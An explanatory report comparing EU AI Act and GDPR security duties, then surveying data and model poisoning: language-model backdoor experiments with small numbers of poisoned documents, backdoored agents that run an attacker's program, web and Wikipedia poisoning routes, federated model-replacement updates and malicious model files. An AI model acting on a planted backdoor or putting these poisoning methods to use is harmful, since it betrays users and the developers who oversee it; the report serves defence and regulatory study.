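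Most publishers of general-purpose models fall below the threshold and have no cybersecurity duty under these provisions. If the heart-monitor company builds on such a model, it is responsible for the resulting system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study of hiring software built on another firm's model, concludes that the provider of the finished system is responsible for compliance but may struggle to get the technical information needed to prove it.

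Article 25(4) should help, because it will require the company and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance each supplier will give. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement gives the company leverage over the model's publisher that it lacks under the GDPR. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so a specialised heart-rhythm model that a university lab posts online for anyone to download would come with no such agreement.

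### The draft European standard

The AI Act leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the standard for Article 15(5), draft prEN 18282 (2026). The Commission originally wanted standards for the Act by April 2025, but the public enquiry on this one opened in May 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, took comments until 15 July. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027, and the text may change before then.

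The draft is organised around the wording of Article 15(5). One chapter sets out the measures, with a section for each of the five threats, divided into parts for each of the five verbs. Other chapters cover testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning, and what the provider must document. Some definitions fill gaps in the Act. A "model flaw" is a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits, and a "control" limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time. Other definitions are wider than the Act's. "Data poisoning" includes tampering with data that a running system retrieves, so it would cover tampering with the clinics' notes as well as the training labels.

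A standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission accepts it and the EU cites it in its Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why.

That presumption would cover only the AI Act, so the company would still have to show separately that its security was appropriate under the GDPR. The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity and puts organisational controls in a non-binding annex. The company could therefore follow every clause and still have the slow alerts and weak passwords that led to the fines against Capita and 23andMe. The draft also does not guarantee that a compliant system will withstand every attack.

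### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems of any risk level, from design to disposal. They divide responsibility among developers, the "system operators" who deploy AI, and the "data custodians" who control data access and integrity.

Some of the code's provisions are far more specific than Article 15(5). Because developers who train on public data may discover poisoning only after training, if at all, the code requires them to record where the data came from. The record should include the web address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a page carried poisoned text in March, the developer can check whether it collected the page that month.

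The code also requires developers to publish fingerprints of the model components they release, so that customers can check that a download is genuine. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing. Developers must repeat their checks on data when they revise a model in response to user feedback, which would include revisions based on the "false alarm" button that nurses press on the heart-monitor company's product. The code adds that anyone using personal data may have data protection duties.

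The government planned the code as the basis for an international standard. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has since issued that standard as EN 304 223, based on the same 13 principles. It is a European Standard ("EN"), but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards, so following EN 304 223 gives a company no presumption of conformity. In a GDPR case, a court might well consult either document to establish what good practice was in 2026, and a company that had ignored both would have to explain why.

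### Where the AI Act and the GDPR overlap

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place, so both laws can apply to the same attack.

Only the AI Act would apply if the heart-monitor company trained a second model to predict when a monitor is about to fail, using voltages and temperatures from a factory test bench. None of this data relates to a person, but the model is still likely to be high-risk because a monitor that fails without warning could endanger a patient.

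| Event | GDPR, Article 32 | AI Act, Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder relabels the heart traces that train the medical monitor's model | Applies | Applies from August 2028 |
| An intruder relabels the data behind the sleep score | Applies | Does not apply if the system is not high-risk |
| A saboteur alters the test-bench data for the failure model | Does not apply, as the data is not personal | Applies from August 2028 |
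| A thief copies a backup of the traces | Applies | Largely irrelevant, as nobody altered the system or attacked the model |
| The downloaded model contains a backdoor | Applies once the model handles patients' data | Applies from August 2028 |

The third row can change when the product goes on sale. A voltage reading from a monitor in a patient's bedroom may well be personal data if it is stored under a serial number that can be traced to the patient. The GDPR would then protect the readings collected in use, but not the test-bench data used to develop the model.

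### Whether the special rules add protection

Much of Article 15(5) resembles Article 32 with an added list. Both laws require security appropriate to the risk, and the list applies only "where appropriate". The law firm Lewis Silkin complained in April 2024 that the Act gave little explanation of the threats or of which defences might be appropriate. It suggested that companies meanwhile consult a report in which NIST, the American standards agency, called existing defences "incomplete at best". Punzi and colleagues still find that the Act offers "limited operational guidance".

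Attempts to turn the Act into a checklist run into the same difficulty. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) matched the Act's requirements with ways of verifying them. For robustness to attacks they list only red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Elsewhere they borrow mature procedures from the GDPR because the Act lacks its own. If assessors have to use the GDPR to check compliance with the Act, the Act may not be adding much yet.

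Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, whereas the general duty in Article 32 also requires organisational measures. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must take organisational measures under Article 15(5) too. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, assumes in its non-binding guide that they must. If AESIA is wrong, Article 32 requires measures such as security training for the people who handle the labels, but Article 15(5) does not. Article 4 of the AI Act requires providers to support their staff's AI literacy but does not mention security.

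In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council take a different view of the Act, describing its requirements as a response to risks specific to AI, including attacks by third parties, that adds to product law without duplicating it. However, they were comparing the Act with laws such as the medical device rules, not with the GDPR. The component-by-component reading by Nolte and colleagues better supports the view that the Act adds something. Under Article 32, a company could write a single risk assessment for its whole IT system without mentioning the downloaded model, but Article 15(5), as they read it, would not allow this.

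In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) doubts that meeting legal requirements is enough. He examines developers' use of language models to build security systems and finds many risks that conflict with good practice and EU security obligations. His remedies include following stricter norms than the law requires and, in some situations, not using the technology.

The sceptics are mostly right about the heart-monitor company's patient data. A company that had taken Article 32 seriously would already have restricted access to its labels, kept old versions of its datasets and checked its downloads. Article 15(5) mainly means that the company can no longer argue that poisoning was too unusual to consider. The Act makes a bigger difference where the GDPR applies weakly or not at all, as with the test-bench data and the model's publisher.

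The complaint about "where appropriate" is fair, but a fixed list of defences would soon be out of date. As a compromise, the draft standard lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another, provided it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The provider would still have a lot of discretion, but it would have to write down its reasons before an attack, so it could not tailor them to what went wrong.

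## How poisoned training data changes a model

How much a company should spend on defences against data poisoning depends partly on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Since 2025 there has been good evidence that, for simple attacks, this amount hardly grows with the size of the training set. Earlier experiments mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack.

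Data poisoning is deliberate interference with training data, but a model can also learn the wrong thing without an attacker.

### Bias, honest error and drift

A model's mistake is the result of poisoning only if somebody meant the model to learn it. Suppose the heart-monitor model misses irregular rhythms in patients over 80. The company may have collected few traces from people of that age, which is a bias in the data, or a tired reviewer may have misread their traces, which is an honest error. The cause may also be data drift, a gradual change in the real world that makes old data misleading. For example, clinics might have started prescribing a drug that alters the shape of older patients' heartbeats, so traces from two years ago no longer resemble today's.

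These problems need different remedies. For statistical bias, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend auditing the training data and making it more representative. For poisoning, they recommend looking for anomalous records and securing the pipeline. The remedy for drift is newer data. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* notes that drift can reduce performance and create new vulnerabilities.

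Poisoning can also start earlier than drift. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the American edition of the agencies' guidance, lists maliciously modified data as a risk from collection onwards, but drift only from deployment onwards. A company that waits for live performance to fall before checking for poisoned data is checking very late, and the fall may well be due to drift.

Poisoned labels can also do more damage than the same number of honest mistakes. If careless reviewers scatter 400 wrong labels across 200,000 traces, only 0.2% of the labels are wrong and the model will probably still work well. An attacker can put all 400 on one rare rhythm and train the model to miss it.

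### General damage and backdoors

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, for instance by scrambling labels at random. The company would probably notice, because the model would score badly on ordinary tests. A more careful attacker targets one kind of case, such as the rare rhythm. The company could still find this by testing that rhythm separately.

A backdoor is harder to find. Suppose an attacker adds the same faint blip to a few hundred dangerous traces and labels them normal. Only the blip distinguishes these traces from other dangerous ones, so the model reduces its training errors by learning that a blip means "normal". It still learns from the rest of the data to recognise dangerous rhythms when the blip is absent. Anyone who can later add the blip to a live reading can suppress the warning. The model still passes the company's tests because the test set contains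 no blips.

### The experiment with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

Researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each model read about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

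The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would likewise write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, without first teaching the model to follow instructions.

To measure success, they gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If the model gives the tokens it writes probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

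perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250. In the runs with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's published charts, the backdoor began to appear in the two largest models after they had been trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. This suggests that 100 was too few because training would have ended before the backdoor appeared.

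### The arithmetic, and why the count matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The smallest model had 600 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of its training data. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so their share was 0.00016%. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035%.

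| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

Earlier experiments had often used a share of 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length.

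In these experiments, adding clean data did not weaken the poison, even though it lowered the percentage of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Clean documents also don't contain the trigger, so they probably do little to contradict what the model has learned about it.

If 25,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 99% of them, 250 still get through, which is enough for the attack to work. Spot checks are even less useful. If the largest model's training set consisted of documents of about 1,000 tokens each, it would contain 260 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

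Anthropic argues that getting any poisoned documents into a particular training set was already a bigger constraint on attackers than the number they could write. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. The defender does have this advantage in principle, but using it requires knowing what to look for.

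### Poisoning during fine-tuning

The heart-monitor company downloaded its model, so the fine-tuning results are closer to its situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model anyone can download, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The backdoor passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. At the upper end, that is 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The researchers fitted a curve to these results:

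success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Other formulas could fit the same points, so the curve's exact shape is unreliable, but dataset size clearly has only a weak effect.

The training settings mattered much more. With a higher learning rate, which makes each example move the weights further, 20 poisoned examples were enough, while the lowest rate tested required 90. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), which reviews earlier backdoor research, also reports that tens of poisoned examples can be enough.

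A heart-rhythm model might need more or fewer poisoned examples than a chatbot. But if it needs about 90, a reviewer who labels one trace a minute could poison enough of them in an hour and a half. The cap of 20 traces per monitor would help against hijacked devices, since an attacker would need at least five of them to supply 90 traces. It would not stop the reviewer, who sees traces from thousands of monitors.

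### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues tested a simplified version of this process by training models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 100 corrective examples. However, the researchers knew exactly which behaviour to correct, which made the defence easier, and they did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of the process.

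In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a much more dangerous backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models in three further stages on clean data to make them agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

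The most effective version of the attack used a trigger made of ordinary text that could appear naturally in a user's request. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. It succeeded on 13.1% of requests with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. On requests without the trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved. Poisoned and clean models also scored about the same on general tests (58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size), so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

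This experiment extends the 2025 result by showing that backdoors can survive clean training and cause serious harm. But it used a lot of poison, about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500 documents and used a rarer trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests, and they ran that test on a single model. These results don't show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent.

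*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that later training removed most of the effect of a different kind of poison, which had no trigger and promoted one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the poisoned model's rate fell to 54.0% and the clean model's to 51.3%. The smallest model kept more of the bias, so larger size helped the defender in this study, unlike in the work of Hu and colleagues, where it helped the attacker.

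The results may be compatible. A general preference can shape many answers, so ordinary fine-tuning has many chances to weaken it, while clean fine-tuning data may never affect a behaviour that depends on a particular trigger. But the studies also differ in their models, poison and training methods, and nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question. All of the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

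### How poison gets in from the web

Outsiders usually can't edit a developer's dataset, but they can publish web pages that the developer may collect. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could exploit this cheaply. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images later. If a site's domain name has expired by then, whoever buys it controls what the next developer downloads from that site, even though the list has not changed.

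According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's account of this research, an attacker could often buy control of enough addresses for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Curators can defend against this by publishing a fingerprint of each file when they compile the list, so developers can reject any file that has since changed.

Wikipedia had a different weakness because it publishes a snapshot of its text twice a month at predictable times. A malicious edit made just before the snapshot would stay in the downloaded copy even if a volunteer corrected the live page minutes later. The 2023 research estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Souly and colleagues estimated that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a well-known training dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share of poisoned data used to train their largest model. Wikipedia could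 make the attack harder by varying the order of its snapshots or holding back recent edits until someone has reviewed them.

Neither remedy works for text crawled from the open web, which has no curator and changes constantly. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison could get in through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they simulated adding poison to those comments, text-extraction software captured 71.9% of it, and 5.5% of the captured poison passed the later filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of pages.

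At that rate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Automated tools could manage a spam campaign that large. The real number may be higher, because the researchers did not post on live websites and could not see how many block bots. It may also vary between developers, who filter their data in different ways.

### Medical misinformation

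Poisoned data can be dangerous even without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on medical language models by adding false medical articles to The Pile, a popular training dataset that includes medical research. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they generated 150,000 such articles within 24 hours.

In one test, researchers used 2,000 articles to replace 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The model then produced 4.8% more harmful content. This effect is modest, but it could matter a lot in a system that many patients use. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on PSNet from the US health research agency AHRQ, concludes that such models could compromise patient safety.

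The poisoned models could still do well on common benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* sensibly concludes that developers should not use benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety, and recommends also comparing models' answers with biomedical databases.

TechSpot points out that the finding also applies to misinformation that nobody planted. The web already contains a lot of false medical advice, and a model can learn from it. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who worked on the study, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data". It may make little practical difference to a hospital choosing a model whether the false vaccine articles came from an attacker or from sincere believers. It matters more to an investigator, because an attacker may try again.

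### Filtering, source checks and trigger detection

Filters already discard most web text, mainly for low quality. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of the captured pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of those with natural comments. The filters therefore removed most of the poisoned pages, but at a rate only slightly higher than for the other pages.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison, like that in the 250-document experiment, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. Hu and colleagues had their best results with poison written as ordinary prose, which contains little that a filter would detect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

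Checking sources is more promising, particularly for a company that knows where its data comes from. The heart-monitor company can trace each reading to a device and each label to a reviewer. It can then compare reviewers or remove everything a suspect reviewer labelled. Developers who train on web-scale data know less about their sources, but they could strip out comments or flag pages where new comments have appeared since the last crawl. They could also accept a claim only if it appears on many unrelated sites, although this would discard some true information published on only one site.

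The company cannot check the sources behind its downloaded model in the same way. The agencies advise asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate has limited value because it covers only the compromised material the developer knows about, but a developer that can't describe its sources at all is a poor choice for a medical product.

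Trigger detection tools look for the backdoor itself. Some flag unusual words in the input, while others try to reconstruct a trigger from the model or look for weight patterns typical of backdoors. Souly and colleagues warn that tools that flag unusual words may raise false alarms, because real data contains many oddities. Heart traces, for example, contain irregularities caused by loose electrodes and patients' movements. These tools would also struggle with the more effective of the two triggers that Hu and colleagues tested, because it was ordinary text.

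For this reason, Hu and colleagues favour checking what an agent is about to do, whatever prompted it. A developer can limit the agent's permissions or ask a person to approve risky commands. The heart-monitor company could similarly add a fixed rule outside the model that alerts a nurse whenever the trace shows a long pause between beats. The rule would miss subtler problems, but poisoned training data could not change it.

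### Retraining and unlearning

A company can remove a backdoor by deleting the poisoned data and retraining the model, but only if it finds enough of the poison. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker planted 500 and investigators found only 250, retraining on data that still contained the other 250 could recreate it. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes this as the usual difficulty in practice, because the company can identify only part of the poison and the rest brings the trigger back.

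Training the existing model further on clean data is cheaper and sometimes works. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned data at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost disappeared. In their longer pretraining tests, the backdoor faded slowly, and they could not predict how quickly.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it in full. Much of the research has been about privacy, where a company that is asked to erase a patient's data knows exactly which data to remove. After a poisoning attack, the company usually has only a partial list of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for that situation which reduced the average loss of accuracy caused by unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%.

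But unlearning often fails even with a complete list. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers use "machine unlearning" too loosely, cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the data to be forgotten was all poisoned. Existing methods often left the harmful behaviour in place, across several kinds of attack and model. Poison teaches a model a rule, and the model may keep following that rule after it can no longer reproduce the examples. A company that checks only whether the model has forgotten the altered traces could therefore wrongly conclude that the harmful behaviour is gone.

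Attackers can also target unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes how users could submit data designed to take a lot of time and computing power to remove, and then ask the company to remove it.

For now, the heart-monitor company should not rely on unlearning to repair a poisoned model. Going back to a version of the dataset and model from before the attack, and adding later data only after checking it, would be safer. The company would lose some useful training data, and somebody would have to work out when the attack began. If the backdoor was already in the model the company downloaded, it has no clean version to go back to.

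## How the model itself can be poisoned

An attacker who cannot reach a company's training data may still be able to corrupt its model directly. Lawyers and researchers both call this model poisoning, but they tend to use the term for different attacks.

### Two meanings of model poisoning

In Article 15(5) of the AI Act, model poisoning means corrupting a ready-made component used in training, such as the model that the heart-monitor company downloaded. The attacker corrupts the model before the company downloads it.

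Researchers who discuss model poisoning more often mean attacks on federated learning. NIST (2025) defines model poisoning as an attempt to modify a trained model directly, and notes that most known attacks target federated systems. In these attacks, the attacker controls one or more participants and sends poisoned updates to the central server.

A company needs separate defences against poisoned components and poisoned updates, because a good rule for combining updates does not protect against a backdoor in the model that training started from. A poisoned component comes from one supplier, usually once, so the company can take weeks to examine it. Poisoned updates can arrive in every round of training, from any of thousands of devices.

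Even specialists' lists mix up poisoning and supply chain compromise. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) lists "tainted open-source models" under poisoning and "compromised pre-trained model" under supply chain, so two people could log the same incident under different headings.

He also sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between May and November 2025. Seven were supply-chain attacks and 117 involved misuse or unreliable outputs, which leaves at most nine for poisoning and five other categories combined. That suggests model poisoning is rare, but the database can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so it could miss well-hidden backdoors.

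### How one participant can steer a federated model

Suppose the heart-monitor company adopted federated learning. In each round, the server would send the current model to a selection of monitors. Each monitor would train its copy on its own readings, calculate how much every weight should change, and send those changes back as its update. The server would average the updates and apply the result. For a single weight, with updates u₁ to uₙ:

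new weight = old weight + (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n

Suppose ten monitors send updates for a weight. Nine are uncompromised and send values between 0.92 and 1.08, which average 1. The tenth has been hijacked and sends 100. The mean is (9 + 100) / 10 = 10.9, so one monitor has moved the weight almost eleven times as far as it should have.

The attacker can also aim for a particular result. To make the mean 3, the hijacked monitor would send 21, because (9 + 21) / 10 = 3. NIST calls this model boosting or model replacement. Many systems make this attack easier by giving more influence to participants with more data. If nine monitors hold 100 traces each and the tenth falsely reports 900, its update gets half the total weight.

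According to NIST, an attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the participants to ruin the whole model. Adding a backdoor can take fewer participants, but most backdoors fade unless the compromised participants take part regularly. Backdoors last longer if the attacker puts them in the weights the model uses least.

The size of the network therefore gives the company some protection. If each round used 100 of its 40,000 monitors, a single hijacked monitor would take part about once every 400 rounds. An attacker would need to hijack about 400 monitors to average one per round. Hijacking that many is plausible if all the monitors share the same security flaw.

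NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out, but it lists several real cases. They include Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to retrain by sending millions of emails. Both systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, as a federated heart model would.

### Median and trimmed mean

The server can combine updates using a rule that extreme values barely affect, such as the median or a trimmed mean, and apply it to each weight separately. The median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two if the number of updates is even. A trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

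| What the ten monitors send | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (drops one from each end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest updates near 1, one attacker sends 100 | 10.9 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Nine honest updates near 1, one attacker sends 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Eight honest updates of 1, two honest updates of 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.63 |

Both rules withstand the attacker who sends 100, but the median fails once attackers make up half of the participants, and the trimmed mean fails once they outnumber the updates that the server drops from each end. If two monitors sent 100 and the server dropped only one update from each end, the trimmed mean would be about 13.

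The last row shows how these rules can reduce accuracy. Suppose there is no attack and the two monitors that sent 6 belong to children, whose heartbeats differ from adults'. The median discards everything the model could have learned from those monitors. The trimmed mean keeps some of it, but a server that dropped two updates from each end would lose it all.

The more the honest participants' data differ, the more accuracy the company would lose. If everyone's data looked alike, it would lose very little. But patients differ a lot, and accuracy matters most for those with rare rhythms. A company that uses these rules should therefore measure accuracy separately for small groups, such as children, because the model could get worse for them while the overall score stays high.

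Other defences have a similar drawback. A server can cap the size of each update or add random noise so that no participant has much influence. NIST finds that these measures protect only partly against the attack and usually reduce accuracy.

### How attackers adapt

An attacker who knows the rule can send an update that looks honest. In the table's second row, the hijacked monitor sends 0.92, the same as the lowest honest update. No filter could reasonably reject it, yet it pulls the result down by about 0.01 under every rule. Over 100 rounds, the shift would total about 1, as much as one honest round moves the weight.

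Later updates from the honest monitors would pull the weight back, partly undoing an ordinary error. They are less likely to undo a backdoor, because the monitors' readings, like clean data in general, never contain the trigger.

NIST describes a general method in which attackers calculate the most damaging update that still satisfies the server's checks. A defence that performs well against crude attacks may therefore fail against someone who has studied it. Neither attackers nor defenders seem close to a definitive method. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on federated systems that already use robust rules, in which the malicious participants do not need to coordinate. *EnCAgg* (2026) groups similar updates to counter attackers who change their behaviour over time.

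The company could also test the combined model on a trusted set of traces before sending it back to the monitors. That would catch a general decline in performance, and a drop on one rhythm if the test set contained enough examples of it, but it would miss a backdoor for the same reason that ordinary tests miss one after data poisoning.

### Secure aggregation and the conflict with privacy

Data protection authorities see advantages in federated learning. The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* from AEPD, Spain's regulator, points out that keeping raw data at its source reduces privacy risk.

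The updates can still leak information about the data used to compute them, as the textbook chapter *Privacy in machine learning* explains. An update from one patient's monitor might reveal that the patient has an irregular rhythm. Developers therefore often add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, not the individual ones.

In one common design, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose monitors A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. A and B share the number 37, A and C share 12, and B and C share 5.

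- A sends 1.0 + 37 + 12 = 50.0
- B sends 0.9 − 37 + 5 = −31.1
- C sends 1.1 − 12 − 5 = −15.9

Each number looks random, but the secrets cancel out in the total: 50.0 − 31.1 − 15.9 = 3.0. The server divides by three and gets the correct mean of 1.0.

Suppose C is hijacked and its real update is 100. It sends 83, which looks no stranger than the others. The total becomes 101.9 and the mean about 34, which shows that something is wrong but not which participant caused it. The server can't take a median either, because that requires the individual values. If C sent a small, plausible update instead, the server would not detect it.

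Checking participants is difficult even without secure aggregation. Pustozerova and Mayer note that it is hard to analyse whether a participant's contribution is correct because its training data is secret. A company that held all the traces centrally could look up a suspicious one and ask a cardiologist about it.

The conflict also matters legally because the GDPR's security principle covers alteration as well as disclosure. A company therefore can't defend a system that is easy to poison just by showing that it is private. The privacy principles that netidee, an Austrian project blog, attributes to Bonawitz and colleagues include strict limits on who can see intermediate results, but a server needs those results to look for poisoning.

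### Attempts to have both

The simplest compromise is to hide updates within groups. A server could divide 1,000 monitors into 20 groups of 50, use secure aggregation inside each group, and take the median of the 20 group averages. It would never see an individual update, and three hijacked monitors could corrupt at most three groups. But ten hijacked monitors in ten different groups would corrupt half of the groups, and the median would fail with only 1% of the monitors hijacked.

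Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. A monitor could use one to prove that every number in its update lies between −2 and 2. The server would then reject an update of 100 without seeing it. The server would still have to accept 0.92, which is within that range, and small battery-powered devices may struggle with the extra computation.

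Researchers have been working on such combinations for years. *PRoVeFL* (2026), which aims for aggregation that is private, robust and verifiable, cites a system from 2024 that used zero-knowledge proofs. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) also tries to combine privacy with resistance to malicious participants. ("Byzantine" is computer scientists' word for participants who may behave in any way at all, including dishonestly.)

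*DIST-FL* (2026) is about aggregation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to see inside. Software there can inspect every update, reject the suspicious ones and release only the result, which makes it possible to use the median again. The patients then have to trust the chip and its software instead of the company.

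None of these methods solves the problem of small, plausible updates, which would be hard to reject even if the server could see them. Federated learning would be a reasonable way for the heart-monitor company to hold less patient data, but it would not protect well against poisoning.

### Malicious model files and backdoored weights

The company does not use federated learning, so its main worry is the model it downloaded, which could be dangerous in two separate ways.

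Opening a saved model can run malicious code if the file is in a format such as Python's pickle. A pickle file contains a series of steps for rebuilding the model, and whoever wrote it can include a step that installs a program or copies the company's passwords, even if the model works perfectly.

Alternatively, the file may be harmless to open but contain weights with a backdoor. Formats such as safetensors, which hold no executable code, protect only against files that run malicious code when opened. A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the weights, so a poisoned model can be a valid safetensors file. Similarly, a fingerprint or digital signature can confirm who published the weights but not how they behave.

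A safe weight file also doesn't protect a company from malicious code that comes with it. Some models need their own code to define how the layers fit together, and the company has to run that code to use the model. NIST describes "architectural" backdoors, in which an attacker changes the model's structure during training. A company that downloads code as well as weights should have somebody read the code.

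An attacker can add a backdoor to a model without having its original training data. NIST describes a technique in which the attacker works backwards from a finished model to find a suitable trigger, then retrains the model to respond to it. An attacker could do this to a popular heart-rhythm model and publish the altered copy under a similar name.

A model can also change after a clean download. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw tool to reach Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own computer, and persistently poison a model's behaviour. They used DNS rebinding, which lets a malicious website reach services meant only for the user's own machine. The company should therefore check its stored model regularly, as well as when it arrives.

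### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A modern model has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell what they do by reading them. Researchers have developed several indirect methods of finding out, which NIST reviewed in 2025.

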